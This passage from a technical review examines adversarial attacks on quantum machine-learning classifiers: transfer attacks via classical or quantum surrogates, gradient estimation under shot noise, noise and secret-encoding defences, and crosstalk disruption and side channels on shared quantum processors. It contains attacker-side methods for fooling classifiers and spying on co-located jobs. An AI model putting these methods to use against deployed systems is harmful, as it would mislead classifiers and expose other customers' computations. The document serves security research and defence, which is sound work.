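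Differences in margin may also explain why one model is easier to fool than another, but most of the transfer studies do not report margins. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* tested two four-qubit models with the same design. Their clean accuracies were 92.2% and 86.8%, and their median absolute expectation values on correctly classified attack samples were 0.54 and 0.07, respectively. Direct FGSM with ε = 0.10 fooled the narrow-margin model on 53.3% of the attack samples it had classified correctly and the wide-margin model on none. A gap between one quantum and one classical model may therefore also come from how each was trained.

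### What this means for a quantum advantage

Resistance to transferred attacks is useful, but only until the attacker finds a better surrogate. It is not robustness, because the same amplitude-encoded models fail quickly under direct attacks. Adversarial examples exist for these models, but attacks built on a classical surrogate perturb the input in the wrong direction to reach them.

The evidence also comes from fewer independent groups than papers, since Usman co-authored the residual-network paper and the studies by West and colleagues and by Krumtünger and colleagues. Anil and colleagues and Wendlinger and colleagues independently found similar resistance, so the result for ordinary amplitude encoding seems solid. The claim that quantum attacks generally fool classical models has much weaker support.

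Amplitude encoding still lacks a control like the Fourier network. The natural candidate is a classical model that learns the matrices M_c directly. If it resisted attacks transferred from convolutional networks as well as the quantum circuit does, the same protection would not require a quantum computer. If it did not, something about how quantum circuits restrict or learn these matrices would explain the quantum circuit's resistance.

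Differences in the features the models use could still help detect attacks. West and colleagues propose running a classical and a quantum model on every input and raising an alarm when they disagree. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked clothing images, the convolutional network and the 500-layer quantum model disagreed on 736 of the attacked images, but also on 227 of the clean ones. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, about 97% of the alarms would be false. The false alarms are largely due to the quantum model's 74% accuracy on clean images, so a more accurate model would help. An attacker could also avoid the alarm with an example that both models give the same wrong label. The attacks West and colleagues made on their quantum model are a possible starting point for finding one.

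### What a black-box attacker could do now

Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a transfer attack on a quantum classifier offered as a cloud service. The attacker trains a classical surrogate on the labels that the service returns. Using fewer queries saves money but makes the surrogate less accurate. Krumtünger and colleagues showed that an attacker with similar training data may need no queries.

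The transfer results suggest that an attacker should match the surrogate to the target's encoding. A Fourier network is a reasonable surrogate for a re-uploading model. For a model that uses amplitude encoding, the attacker could train a quantum surrogate, as Lu and colleagues suggested in 2020. The successful transfer of attacks from a 200-layer circuit to a 500-layer one supports using a quantum surrogate, although the two circuits had the same basic design and were trained on the same kind of data. Transfer between quantum models with different designs is largely untested.

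Training a quantum surrogate does not require a quantum computer. West and colleagues simulated all their ten- and twelve-qubit circuits on classical machines. An attacker could also skip the circuit and train the matrices M_c. Regularising the surrogate may help further, as it did for re-uploading models. If the encoding is unknown, the attacker could train one surrogate for each common encoding and look for a perturbation that fools all of them.

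An attack developed in simulation must also work on a real device. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, examples calculated in a simulator also fooled the wide-margin classifier when it ran on an IBM processor, where it had labelled all the unaltered network-attack samples correctly. But the attacker knew the trained model. *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), a study on trapped-ion hardware, also assumes full knowledge of the model, to separate the effects of the hardware from those of an imperfect surrogate. Surrogates and hardware have each been studied, but these experiments do not combine them in a complete black-box attack.

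Attackers can also search for errors by querying the target, without using a surrogate. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) includes such searches alongside transfer attacks on six classical and two quantum model types. One of its methods uses 600 queries per input. At 1,000 shots per query, that would be 600,000 circuit runs for one adversarial example, whereas a surrogate, once trained, can produce any number of examples.

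Surrogates would be hardest to build for quantum models that classical computers cannot simulate, or for data that are quantum from the start. Krumtünger and colleagues suggest that a quantum model may need such features before its robustness differs fundamentally from a classical model's. Even then, an attacker might not need to reproduce the whole model. The Fourier network had only 32 of the re-uploading model's possible frequencies, and the linear classifier relied mainly on ring averages, yet attacks made for both transferred.

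## Whether measurement helps the attacker or the defender

An attacker without a good surrogate model has to learn about a quantum classifier by running it, and each run gives only one random result. The classifier's owner also has to estimate every score from these random results before assigning a label. The resulting sampling error, called shot noise, makes labels near the decision threshold easier to flip, but it also means that measuring the gradients used in most attacks takes many runs.

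### Shrinking the margin

Suppose each shot gives +1 or −1, and the sign of the average over s shots determines the label. If the exact average has the correct sign and lies a margin m away from zero, the probability of a wrong label is at most

exp(−s·m²/2)

With a margin of 0.2 and 1,000 shots, the bound on the error rate is about two in a billion. An attacker can make the label unreliable by shrinking the margin enough, without pushing the average past zero. The table gives approximate error rates, which are lower than the bound.

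| Margin | 100 shots | 1,000 shots | 10,000 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 0.02 | 42% | 26% | 2% |

With 1,000 shots, an attacker who cuts the margin from 0.2 to 0.02 gets a wrong label in about a quarter of runs. This takes 90% of the change needed to reach the threshold, so shot noise helps the attacker only slightly. With 100 shots, cutting the margin to 0.063 gives the same error rate and takes about two thirds of the change. But shot noise hurts an attacker who needs a dependable result. To get a wrong label in 95% of 1,000-shot runs, the attacker must push the average about 0.05 past the threshold.

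Repeated queries help the attacker more. If a service reruns the circuit for every submission, an input with a 26% error rate has about a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong label in ten submissions. An attacker who sees only labels can also use how often they disagree to estimate each input's margin, or distance from the threshold, and pick the easiest targets. With 100 shots and a margin of 0.1, for example, about 16% of runs give the wrong label. Storing and reusing the first label for each input would prevent both.

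Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, tested a defence on a noisy classifier of iris flowers. For one input, the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 54.5% before an attack and 53.0% after it. It mislabelled the attacked input with 50 shots but labelled it correctly with 500 and 5,000. The error at 50 shots is weak evidence of the attack's effect, because the classifier would also mislabel the unaltered input in about 26% of such runs, compared with 34% for the attacked one. The attack has a proportionally larger effect at 500 shots, where it raises the expected error rate from 2% to 9%.

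The owner can take more shots, or decline to give a label when the average is too close to zero, though declining lets an attacker force refusals instead of errors. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* suggests using estimated robustness certificates to decide when a system should abstain or warn. The number of shots needed to estimate the probabilities behind its upper bound depends on the number of classes and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of features. For two classes, about 900 shots give an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence, whether the input has 12 features or 784. On IBM hardware, the method's lower bound was below its upper bound for every tested input of two eight-qubit models.

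The shot count controls the error in the estimated probabilities but does not guarantee that a certificate calculated from them is correct. The upper bound can also be loose, because the method searches for a state in which the competing class is clearly more probable. For a classifier that measures one qubit and gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9, the method finds such a state at a trace distance of 0.95, but a state at 0.45 already reaches the threshold.

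### The parameter-shift rule

Most attacks need to know how each input feature affects the loss. If a feature x sets the angle of one rotation gate and everything else stays fixed, the exact score is a simple wave:

f(x) = a + b·cos x + c·sin x

The attacker doesn't need to know a, b or c, because the π/2 shifts used earlier in state-level attacks also give the exact slope for an input feature:

f′(x) = ½ [f(x + π/2) − f(x − π/2)]

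The parameter-shift rule estimates a gradient from the difference between two measured averages, and its large shift keeps the effect of shot noise small. An attacker who used shifts of 0.01 would have to divide the difference by 0.02 instead of 2, which would make the variance 10,000 times as large for the same number of shots.

The two shifted circuits give the slope for only one feature, so an input with d features requires 2d circuits, each run many times. If the circuit uploads each feature twice, the number doubles. One set of shots can give the scores of all classes, but this does not reduce the number of features to test. *When cheap gradients fail* cites a theorem that an attacker can measure only a few gradient components at once in deep, strongly entangling circuits.

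Classical networks have no comparable overhead, because backpropagation reuses the intermediate results of one forward pass. It gets the whole gradient with at most about five times the computation of that pass, however many features there are.

### Shots per feature

*When cheap gradients fail* analyses a variant of FGSM that moves the input a distance ε along the gradient instead of using only the sign of each component. Suppose the attacker uses s shots on each feature, each estimated slope has variance σ²/s, and the true gradient has length g.

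The errors in d − 1 directions turn the estimated gradient away from the true one. Their combined squared length is (d − 1)σ²/s, so for small errors the angle α between the two gradients satisfies

α² ≈ (d − 1)σ² / (s·g²)

If the loss is nearly linear over the step, an exact attack raises it by ε·g and a noisy one by ε·g·cos α. Since cos α is about 1 − α²/2, the loss gap between the two attacks is

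Δ ≈ ε(d − 1)σ² / (2·s·g)

Solving for s gives the number of shots per feature:

s ≈ ε(d − 1)σ² / (2·Δ·g)

If ε, σ and g are all 1 and the attacker accepts a gap of 0.1, the attacker needs 5(d − 1) shots per feature. For an image of 14 by 14 pixels, which has 196 features, that is 975 shots per feature, or about 0.19 million in total. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has four times as many features and requires about 16 times as many shots, with 3,915 for each of its 784 features, or about 3.1 million in total.

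At 100 microseconds per shot, 3.1 million shots take about five minutes. If half the effect of an exact step is enough, an attacker can accept an error √3 times as long as the gradient, which requires only about 0.2 million shots for 784 features. Doubling ε would then make up for the lost effect.

The total grows faster if ε increases with image size. A fixed limit on the change to each pixel allows ε to grow as √d, so keeping the same loss gap requires a total proportional to d²·⁵. For a fixed success rate on inputs at a comparable distance from the decision boundary, the paper derives growth proportional to d².

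### What the simulations add

The team tested the formula on images of digits and clothing with 16 to 784 pixels, using circuits with 4 to 10 qubits and 200 trained layers. The total resources required grew as d³·⁰⁰ for digits and d³·⁰⁷ for clothing, faster than the predicted d²·⁵.

The excess comes mainly from the models, whose gradients shrank as the images grew, with g falling roughly as d⁻⁰·⁷³ for digits. When the team corrected for this, the number of measurements needed per feature grew as d¹·⁴⁶, close to the predicted d¹·⁵. A circuit with two uploads followed almost the same law but required twice as many circuits for each gradient.

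For a 784-pixel digit, the attacker needed about 700,000 shots per feature to come within about 15% of the accuracy loss that an exact gradient would cause. That is roughly 500 million shots, or 15 hours, for one adversarial example. It takes much longer than the five minutes in the worked example largely because these circuits have small gradients.

Shot noise harmed iterative attacks less consistently. The team tested five steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances misclassification against the size of the perturbation. The attack needed about 600 shots per feature to reach full strength with 25 features, and 40,000 with 121. But for three of the four image sizes, a moderately noisy gradient worked better than an exact one, by up to 0.9 percentage points. Random errors in the steps probably helped the search escape poor solutions.

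### The classical baseline

The team also trained classical convolutional networks with similar numbers of parameters. Computing a gradient cost about five times as much as classifying an input at every image size. For the quantum models, the team expressed the cost of an attack in classifications of 100 shots each:

| Features | Classical gradient cost | Quantum gradient cost, digits |
|---|---|---|
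| 16 | 5.4 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6.1 | 21 |
| 121 | 5.4 | 170 |
| 784 | 4.4 | 50,000 |

By this measure, gradients of quantum models are no harder to compute than classical ones for up to 25 features. But the absolute figures depend on how accurate the attack has to be. The last row corresponds to 5 million shots, a hundredth of the number in the 15-hour estimate, because the comparison allows a loss gap of 1. The reported constants imply that even an exact attack on 784 features raises the loss by only about 0.05 on average, so an attacker who changed nothing would be within that gap. The growth with d is therefore better evidence than the ratios or the crossover between 25 and 64 features.

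The assumption that each classification takes a fixed 100 shots is also questionable. An attack that raises the loss by 0.05 can overturn only labels with small margins, while 100 shots leave a standard error of up to 0.1 in each score. The owner would need more shots to determine those labels reliably even without an attack. If larger models have smaller gradients and smaller margins, both the attacker and the owner need more shots.

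### The test on an IBM processor

The hardware test used digits reduced to 12 pixels and a four-qubit circuit on IBM's 156-qubit ibm_boston processor. The team used a perturbation of total length 1 to attack 100 inputs that the model had classified correctly.

| Shots per feature | Accuracy under attack, simulated gradients | Accuracy under attack, hardware gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% | 42.2% |
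| 2,048 | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Exact gradient | 10.0% | – |

More shots made the attack stronger. With 8,192 shots for each shifted circuit, the hardware gradient usually pointed almost exactly in the right direction (median cosine 0.98). Device noise therefore gave little protection once the attacker took enough shots.

Shot noise also gave little protection at this size. Two shots per feature, or 24 in total, were enough to fool the model on more than half of the inputs. Such a small sample gives the perturbation an almost random direction, so the limit on its size must have been large. The experiment evaluated the attacked inputs on an exact simulator, so it included shot noise in the attacker's measurements but not in the owner's.

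### Attackers who avoid the cost

An attacker who knows the circuit and can simulate it doesn't need the parameter-shift rule, because backpropagation through the simulation gives the exact gradient with about as much computation as a classical model requires. *When cheap gradients fail* acknowledges this and claims protection only for circuits that classical computers cannot simulate, but all the models it tested were easy to simulate.

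Adding more pixels in the same way would not change this. The team stored each pixel as the phase of a separate basis state, so q qubits could hold up to 2^q pixels, and a simulator has to track only about as many amplitudes as there are pixels. For 784 pixels, each pass through the circuit applies about 4,000 gates to 1,024 amplitudes, or about 4 million simple updates, compared with 500 million shots on hardware. Models with amplitude encoding are easy to simulate for the same reason.

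Substantial protection requires a circuit that is hard to simulate and receives many features. Angle encoding can use enough qubits to make simulation hard, but the number of features may then be too small for much protection. With 50 features on 50 qubits, the formula gives about 12,000 shots under the same assumptions as before, which take a little over a second. If a classical step compresses an image into nine components, as in Nowmi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker needs quantum measurements only for those nine and can calculate the rest of the gradient classically. The formula then gives only 360 shots.

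The analysis also assumes that the attacker estimates the gradient without systematic error and measures one copy of the circuit at a time. Simultaneous-perturbation methods shift all features at once in a random direction and need only two circuits per estimate. With 784 features, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically only about 0.04, so the attacker must still combine many estimates. The paper leaves open whether these methods reduce the total number of measurements for strongly entangling circuits.

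The analysis does not cover gradient-free searches or transfer attacks, which is a serious gap because some surrogates with a matching encoding worked well. An attacker could also reuse a universal perturbation across many inputs, which would reduce the gradient computation needed per input.

### Vanishing gradients and classical simulation

Circuits that are hard to simulate may also be hard to train. Deep random circuits often have barren plateaus, where gradients shrink exponentially with the number of qubits. The shrinking gradients in the team's experiments fit this pattern. They increase the resources an attacker needs, but also the resources the owner needs to train the classifier.

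Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) found in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that designs that avoid barren plateaus are often easier to simulate. A barren plateau arises because the circuit explores an exponentially large space. Many common designs that provably avoid it confine the relevant computation to a small part of that space, which a classical computer can handle, though the simulation may first require some measurements on a quantum device.

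It is hard to defend a classifier by making its gradients take many shots to estimate. A circuit with vanishing gradients needs many shots to train as well as to attack, while one with stable gradients may be open to classical simulation. If an attacker can collect the initial quantum data once and reuse them, computing later gradients requires no further shots.

The evidence does not rule out a classifier that trains well and resists simulation. Cerezo and colleagues examined designs case by case and did not prove that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate. Their argument also concerns how the loss changes with the trained angles, whereas an attacker needs the loss for new inputs. If those inputs are complex quantum states, calculating the loss may require fresh quantum data. For the defence to work, someone has to find such a classifier that also takes many features.

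### Adding noise

*Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* suggests that the randomness of measurement could support robustness guarantees even without added noise. Du and colleagues instead proposed using depolarising noise, which replaces the quantum state with a completely random one with probability p. With K classes, the probability y of a class becomes

ỹ = p/K + (1 − p)·y

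They used differential privacy, a limit on how much a small change of input can alter the output probabilities, to derive a guaranteed radius that grows with the noise. For two classes, no attack within a trace distance of

p(√B − 1) / (2(1 − p))

can change the label that the exact probabilities give, where B is the ratio of the larger noisy probability to the smaller.

However, Du and colleagues proved that this noise never changes the most likely class, so, as in Zhang and colleagues' noise model, it cannot change which states fool the classifier. The guaranteed radius grows only because the proof becomes less conservative, and for two classes it never exceeds the limit that trace distance provides without noise.

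The iris input from their experiment illustrates this. Its correct class has a probability of 0.589 without noise.

| Noise strength p | Guaranteed trace distance | Shots needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 100 times |
| No noise, ordinary trace-distance limit | 0.089 | 1 |

An attacker can average this noise away. The noise multiplies the slopes by 1 − p, so measuring them to the same relative accuracy takes 1/(1 − p)² times as many shots. The owner needs the same increase in shots to read the label, so neither side gains an advantage. An attacker who can simulate the circuit can leave the noise out.

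### Secret random encodings

Averaging fails when the defence relies on a secret the attacker lacks. In Gong and colleagues' defence, the sender and receiver share a secret codebook of operations. The sender applies a random operation E from the codebook to the encoded data, and the receiver reverses it before classification. An attacker who intercepts the state applies a perturbation U without knowing E, so the classifier receives the data altered by E†UE, where E† is the inverse of E.

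The encoding E determines which direction of adjustment to each gate raises the loss. Gong and colleagues proved that the slope of the loss averages exactly zero over the codebook if the random operations are sufficiently varied. Averaging results from many encodings therefore removes the attacker's signal along with the noise.

An attacker who could repeatedly test one fixed encoding would still see a slope. With ten qubits and typical gates, the slope's standard deviation is at most about 0.04, and detecting a slope of that size takes on the order of 500 shots. With 50 qubits, detection takes hundreds of trillions of shots. Small systems should therefore change the encoding often. An attacker who learns the codebook and which encoding is in use can cancel the scrambling completely.

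Gong and colleagues also proposed a version that needs fewer resources because it scrambles small blocks of qubits separately. The proof that its slopes are exponentially small assumes that each of the attacker's gates acts on every block. A rotation of one qubit acts on only one block, so only that block's scrambling affects it, and its slope need not shrink as the register grows. For attacks that alter a few separate qubits, Gong and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes with a secret arrangement of the physical qubits.

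None of these encodings protects against changes made to the data before encoding, because the receiver reverses the random operation exactly and recovers the altered image. The defence is useful for quantum states in transit, but not for a cloud service whose customers submit adversarial images.

### Stopping the encoder early

Sanjaya and colleagues' steering defence uses measurement during encoding. Each round couples the data qubits to an auxiliary qubit, measures that qubit and resets it. Repeated rounds move the data qubits toward the state the usual encoder would prepare, but the defence stops before they reach it. The owner chooses the strength and number of rounds so that accuracy on clean inputs falls by less than 10%.

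The 40-point gain mentioned earlier came from simulations of PGD attacks at ε = 0.1 on a hybrid model that classifies clothing images. That model's clean accuracy fell by 7.84 points. A fully quantum classifier that distinguishes two digits gained 33.05 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A version of the hybrid that steered four qubits together gained only 0.01 points on digits.

Sanjaya and colleagues expect incomplete steering to suppress a perturbation more than the image because the perturbation is smaller. The size difference cannot be the whole explanation, because weakening both by the same factor would leave their relative size unchanged. Their simulations do support stopping early, since the hybrid model's accuracy under FGSM first rose with the number of rounds and then fell as the state approached the usual encoding.

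All the adversarial examples came from the undefended model, which is the main weakness of the evidence. These examples transferred poorly to the steered model, but an attacker who knows about the steering would calculate gradients through it.

Such an attacker would not need to average over random outcomes in a simulation. The procedure discards the result of each auxiliary measurement, so a single density matrix describes the prepared state, and an ordinary computer can calculate that matrix for the small circuits in these experiments. On hardware, the attacker would have to estimate the gradients from repeated runs of the circuit and might need something more complicated than the parameter-shift rule, because each feature affects the steering operation in every round. Running PGD on the complete steered model would show how much of the 40-point gain remains under this attack.

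## Whether attacks through shared quantum hardware work

An attacker who cannot change a classifier's input or circuit might still disturb it by running another program on the same processor. Operations on one qubit slightly affect others, which is called crosstalk. Experiments show that an attacker can use crosstalk from a neighbouring program to spoil a computation or learn something about it. Steering a classifier towards a wrong label is much harder, and the most complete attempt so far did not lower the model's accuracy.

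### How crosstalk arises

The qubits in a trapped-ion processor are charged atoms, and many machines hold them in a row and rotate their states with focused laser beams. Each beam also spills some light onto neighbouring ions and slightly rotates their states, an effect called crosstalk. *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices* (Gicev, Harper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this spillover is exponentially weaker beyond the nearest neighbours. Stray light from ions during measurement is another major source of crosstalk.

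Superconducting qubits are electrical circuits on a chip, controlled by microwave pulses. Their crosstalk comes from couplings that never switch off completely, pulses that reach the wrong qubit, and shared readout equipment. Distance protects them less than it protects qubits in an ion trap. Gicev and colleagues review one experiment in which the effect of a microwave pulse on other qubits did not generally weaken with distance.

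### Imitating an altered input

Crosstalk could act like an adversarial example when a circuit stores data in rotation angles. If an encoding gate multiplies a feature x by a trained weight w, changing the feature to x′ changes the angle by

Δθ = w(x′ − x)

A neighbour whose operations add the same rotation at the right moment has the same effect on that gate without touching the data.

Brügmann, Herr and colleagues tested this idea in *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, published in July 2026. Their target was a smaller version of the re-uploading classifier of plus signs, minus signs and T-shapes described earlier. It compressed images to 16 features each and used four qubits and four layers to sort them into four classes. In simulation, it labelled 87.5% of 200 test images correctly.

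Each feature enters the circuit three times, giving 48 encoding angles, but crosstalk can shift only 16 of them, one per feature. The other 32 are rotations about a different axis, which this machine performs in software without firing a laser. No altered image could produce the same change, because altering a feature changes all three of its angles.

In simulation, an unrestricted PGD attack changed the label of 840 of 1,000 training images. On the 885 images that the model had labelled correctly before the attack, it succeeded 791 times (89%). When the attack could change only the 16 reachable angles, it succeeded on 338 of the same 885 images (38%).

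Both attacks could change each value by up to 1.0, which is not a small perturbation. If the team did not rescale the compressed features, changing all 16 by 1.0 moves the image 2.5 times as far as changing every pixel by 0.1. With a limit of 0.1, the restricted attack succeeded on only 33 images.

### The test on an ion trap

The team randomly chose 50 of the 338 vulnerable images and ran three versions of each on a 12-qubit Alpine Quantum Technologies machine. One was unaltered, one contained the adversarial angles, and one combined the unaltered image with extra rotations on neighbouring ions. The simulator figures below follow from how the team selected the images.

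| Version | Accuracy in the simulator | Accuracy on the ion trap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 64% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 56% |
| Clean, with crosstalk | – | 68% |

The model labelled two more images correctly under crosstalk than without it. With only 50 images, chance could easily explain that increase, and the result is also consistent with a real fall in accuracy of up to about 15 percentage points. Even the adversarial angles, which caused a wrong label every time on the simulator, reduced the number of correct labels by only four on the machine. Hardware errors had already changed many of the labels and hid most of the attack's effect.

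### Whether the output distances show success

Brügmann and colleagues still call the crosstalk attack successful, based on the four measured averages that determine each label. To compare two versions of the images, they calculated the absolute difference between corresponding averages, then took the mean over the four averages and all 50 images.

| Outputs compared | Mean difference |
|---|---|
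| Ion trap, adversarial, and ion trap, crosstalk | 0.1236 |
| Ion trap, clean, and ion trap, crosstalk | 0.1270 |
| Ion trap, clean, and ion trap, adversarial | 0.1452 |
| Simulator, clean, and simulator, adversarial | 0.1682 |
| Ion trap, adversarial, and simulator, adversarial | 0.2532 |
| Ion trap, clean, and simulator, adversarial | 0.2745 |
| Ion trap, crosstalk, and simulator, adversarial | 0.2831 |
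| Ion trap, clean, and simulator, clean | 0.3086 |

The claim of success is based on the first two rows. Under crosstalk, the outputs were slightly closer to the adversarial outputs (0.1236) than to the clean ones (0.1270). This is some evidence that the crosstalk steered the outputs, since a purely random disturbance would usually leave them closer to the clean ones.

However, the two distances differ by only 0.0034, and the paper gives neither error bars nor the distance between repeated runs of the same circuit. Shot noise alone would separate two such runs by about 0.11 with 100 shots per circuit, and by about 0.025 with 2,000 shots, the most this machine allows per job. Even with 2,000 shots, shot noise would give the 0.0034 difference a standard error of about 0.003.

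Variation between images adds further uncertainty, and fifty images are too few to support the claim. If the difference between the two distances had a standard deviation of 0.05 across images, the experiment would need almost 900 images for a mean difference of 0.0034 to reach two standard errors.

The comparison with the simulator suggests the opposite. The team designed the crosstalk to reproduce the simulated adversarial outputs, but the machine's outputs were farther from them with crosstalk (0.2831) than in the clean runs (0.2745). This difference is also small and may be due to chance, but it is more than twice the difference the claim is based on. Repeating the clean runs would provide a baseline, and applying equally strong neighbour rotations in random directions would show whether the attack had any effect beyond that of ordinary noise.

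### What the attacker needed

The attack also assumed unusually good access. The attacker knew the trained model, could calculate its gradients, knew when each encoding gate would run, and could operate neighbouring ions during the victim's circuit. The team ran the victim's gates and the attacker's rotations as part of the same circuit, so they did not have to coordinate two separate customers' jobs.

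The qubit placement also helped the attacker. The victim occupied every second ion, with the attacker's ions in between and at both ends. If a provider instead gave each customer a block of adjacent ions, a neighbouring customer could reach only the qubits at the ends of the victim's block, each from one side.

Even with this placement, crosstalk was weak and hard to aim. The team estimated that about 1% of a rotation carries over to a neighbouring ion. To shift one of the victim's angles by 0.5 radians, the attacker would have to turn the ions on both sides by about 25 radians each, or four full turns. Most of the attacker's ions sat between two victim qubits, so a rotation meant for one also disturbed the other.

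The 1% estimate is an uncertain guide to steering. The team based it on how often neighbouring ions changed from 0 to 1 while the victim's ions rotated. That shows how far an ion turned but not the direction or axis of the turn, and the attack depends on both. The team measured crosstalk from the victim's ions to their neighbours and assumed it was equally strong the other way.

The attack's first stage was meant to identify the victim's circuit from its power use, a side channel (a physical signal that unintentionally reveals information). The team simulated the power measurements rather than taking real ones, and gave each laser pulse a simple rectangular shape. They then compared the victim's power trace with those of 24 candidate circuits. Comparing total running times narrowed the list to three. Of these, the correct circuit's trace was by far the closest to the victim's, at a distance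 of 9.8, compared with 119 and 132 for the other two. However, the correct circuit was among the candidates, and the simulation included no measurement noise.

The later stages required full knowledge of the model, which power traces would not provide. Rotations performed in software leave no power trace, and they contain 64 of this model's 96 trained parameters. Brügmann and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary cloud customers cannot measure the control electronics.

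### Disrupting a neighbour's circuit

Crosstalk works better for adding errors. In an early experiment on IBM processors, described in a review by Gicev and colleagues, Ash-Saki and colleagues ran about 30 two-qubit gates next to a small quantum search circuit, which made right and wrong answers equally likely. The same kind of interference lowered the accuracy of a quantum classifier, and attacks from several pairs of qubits did more damage than attacks from any one pair.

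Later experiments confirm that disruption is possible, but its strength is hard to predict. Harper, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2024), in *Crosstalk Attacks and Defence in a Shared Quantum Computing Environment*, disrupted a three-qubit search on an IBM machine. Attacks from nearby qubits generally did more damage, but the results varied widely depending on which qubits were used. Mehra and Kalev (2024), in *Towards defending crosstalk-mediated attacks in multi-tenant quantum computing*, studied a similar search, and Gicev and colleagues note that adding more attacking gates did not always make the result worse.

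In *QubitVise*, Aranguren Arellano, Xie and Szefer placed attacking circuits on both sides of the victim. This changed the victim's results on Rigetti's Ankaa-3 processor, according to The Quantum Insider's *New Study Warns of Security Risks in Cloud Quantum Computers*.

Attackers may not need to be close to the victim's qubits. *SWAP Attack* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who requests an operation between distant qubits. The compiler must then move quantum states across the chip, which adds gates along the way. Brügmann and colleagues tried this attack on a 54-qubit superconducting processor, using 100 test images. The classifier's accuracy was 80% without interference, 87% and 88% with each of two disturbances alone, and 75% with both. Chance could explain differences of this size, so the test does not show that the attack works on this classifier.

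Interference that relies only on always-on couplings may be weaker still. *Pulse-to-Circuit Characterization of Stealthy Crosstalk Attack on Multi-Tenant Superconducting Quantum Hardware* (2025) describes an attacker who disguises interference as ordinary calibration drift. But in simulations by Shubha and Farheen, which Gicev and colleagues review, this type of crosstalk changed a small trained classifier's outputs by no more than 1%, although it strongly affected some other circuits.

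These results fit the assessment in *Entangled Threats* (Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2025), which divides an attack on a quantum model into five stages, from gathering information to causing damage. Debus and colleagues found that all noise attacks proposed by then aimed to worsen results, not to produce a particular wrong one. Largely the same team attempted the second kind of attack in the ion-trap experiment. Fraunhofer AISEC, one of the institutes involved, publicly presents the experiment as a demonstrated multi-stage attack on a quantum neural network, but the final stage did not reduce accuracy.

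### What a neighbour can learn

Crosstalk can also carry information from the victim to the attacker. Choudhury, Mude and colleagues (2025), in *Crosstalk-induced Side Channel Threats in Multi-Tenant NISQ Computers*, tested this on IBM processors with seven and 16 qubits. They put unused qubits into a state that is sensitive to disturbance, left them idle while two-qubit gates ran on other qubits, and then measured them. Without crosstalk, nearly every run should give only zeros. Gates elsewhere on the chip reduced the number of all-zero results. Measurements of some qubits could be used to tell whether one, two or three gates had run, while other qubits showed no response.

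The team then trained a neural network to identify programs from the number, position and timing of their two-qubit gates. It recognised 336 benchmark circuits with up to 85.7% accuracy. But the network received gate data taken from the circuits themselves, which assumes that an attacker would detect every gate correctly. When the team added errors, accuracy fell to about 71% at the highest error level tested. The hardware experiments show that information leaks, but not that an attacker could identify programs this accurately from real crosstalk. The method also requires the victim's circuit to be on a list of known candidates.

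For a quantum classifier, the gate pattern would reveal the circuit's design but not its trained angles, because models of the same design usually share the same two-qubit gates. Knowing the design could still help an attacker choose a surrogate model for a transfer attack.

Learning a classifier's rotation angles is harder. On the ion trap, Brügmann and colleagues repeated one rotation ten times on each of four qubits and correctly identified its angle from nine possibilities by measuring the neighbouring ions. But a classifier uses many different angles, usually once each. With 1% crosstalk, one quarter-turn on each of the two ions beside a measured ion would make the measured ion read 1 only about once in 4,000 shots.

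Readout may leak information more directly. In *I Know What You Are Reading*, Tan and Szefer (2025) found that readout crosstalk on commercial cloud machines can reveal the state of another user's qubits. A classifier's label comes from its measured qubits, so someone sharing the machine might learn the prediction without knowing anything about the model.

### Whether clouds run two customers' circuits at once

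Most of these attacks need two customers' circuits to run on the same processor at the same time, which commercial services do not generally appear to allow. Gicev and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that providers still control scheduling and that full multi-tenant access is "generally not offered". Choudhury and colleagues state that each user has exclusive access to all the qubits during a session. The Quantum Insider reports that most commercial services run customers' jobs at different times.

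These are outside descriptions, not guarantees from providers. Because they use words such as "generally" and "most", they do not establish that every service keeps customers apart. A customer who depends on exclusivity should confirm with the provider that it has exclusive use of the hardware, including while its job is running.

Quantum processors are scarce, and a customer who uses four qubits of a large machine leaves the rest idle while others wait, so providers have a reason to let customers share machines. Choudhury and colleagues describe a growing trend towards sharing, and Harper and colleagues consider it almost certain that future machines will run several users' circuits at the same time.

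### Defences

The simplest defence is to run one customer's circuit at a time. This prevents crosstalk attacks by other customers, but it leaves qubits idle and lengthens queues. It does not stop insiders, and one customer's circuit can leave traces in the qubits the next customer uses. Gicev and colleagues report that Mi and colleagues found that qubits on IBM's seven-qubit machines could remain correlated with their earlier states after a reset. Mi and colleagues reduced these correlations by repeating the reset a random number of times.

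If customers share a processor, the provider can leave unused "buffer" qubits between them. This should work well against laser spillover in an ion trap, which mostly affects the nearest qubits. On superconducting chips, buffers reduced the damage in several experiments, but they are less reliable because some crosstalk reaches distant qubits. The provider would also have to keep the compiler from routing one customer's operations past another's circuit.

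Mehra and Kalev got the best protection against disruption by combining a buffer qubit with dynamical decoupling, which applies extra pulses to cancel unwanted interactions. But Choudhury and colleagues found that decoupling barely reduced the information leak on one IBM processor, so a provider can't assume that a defence against disruption also prevents spying.

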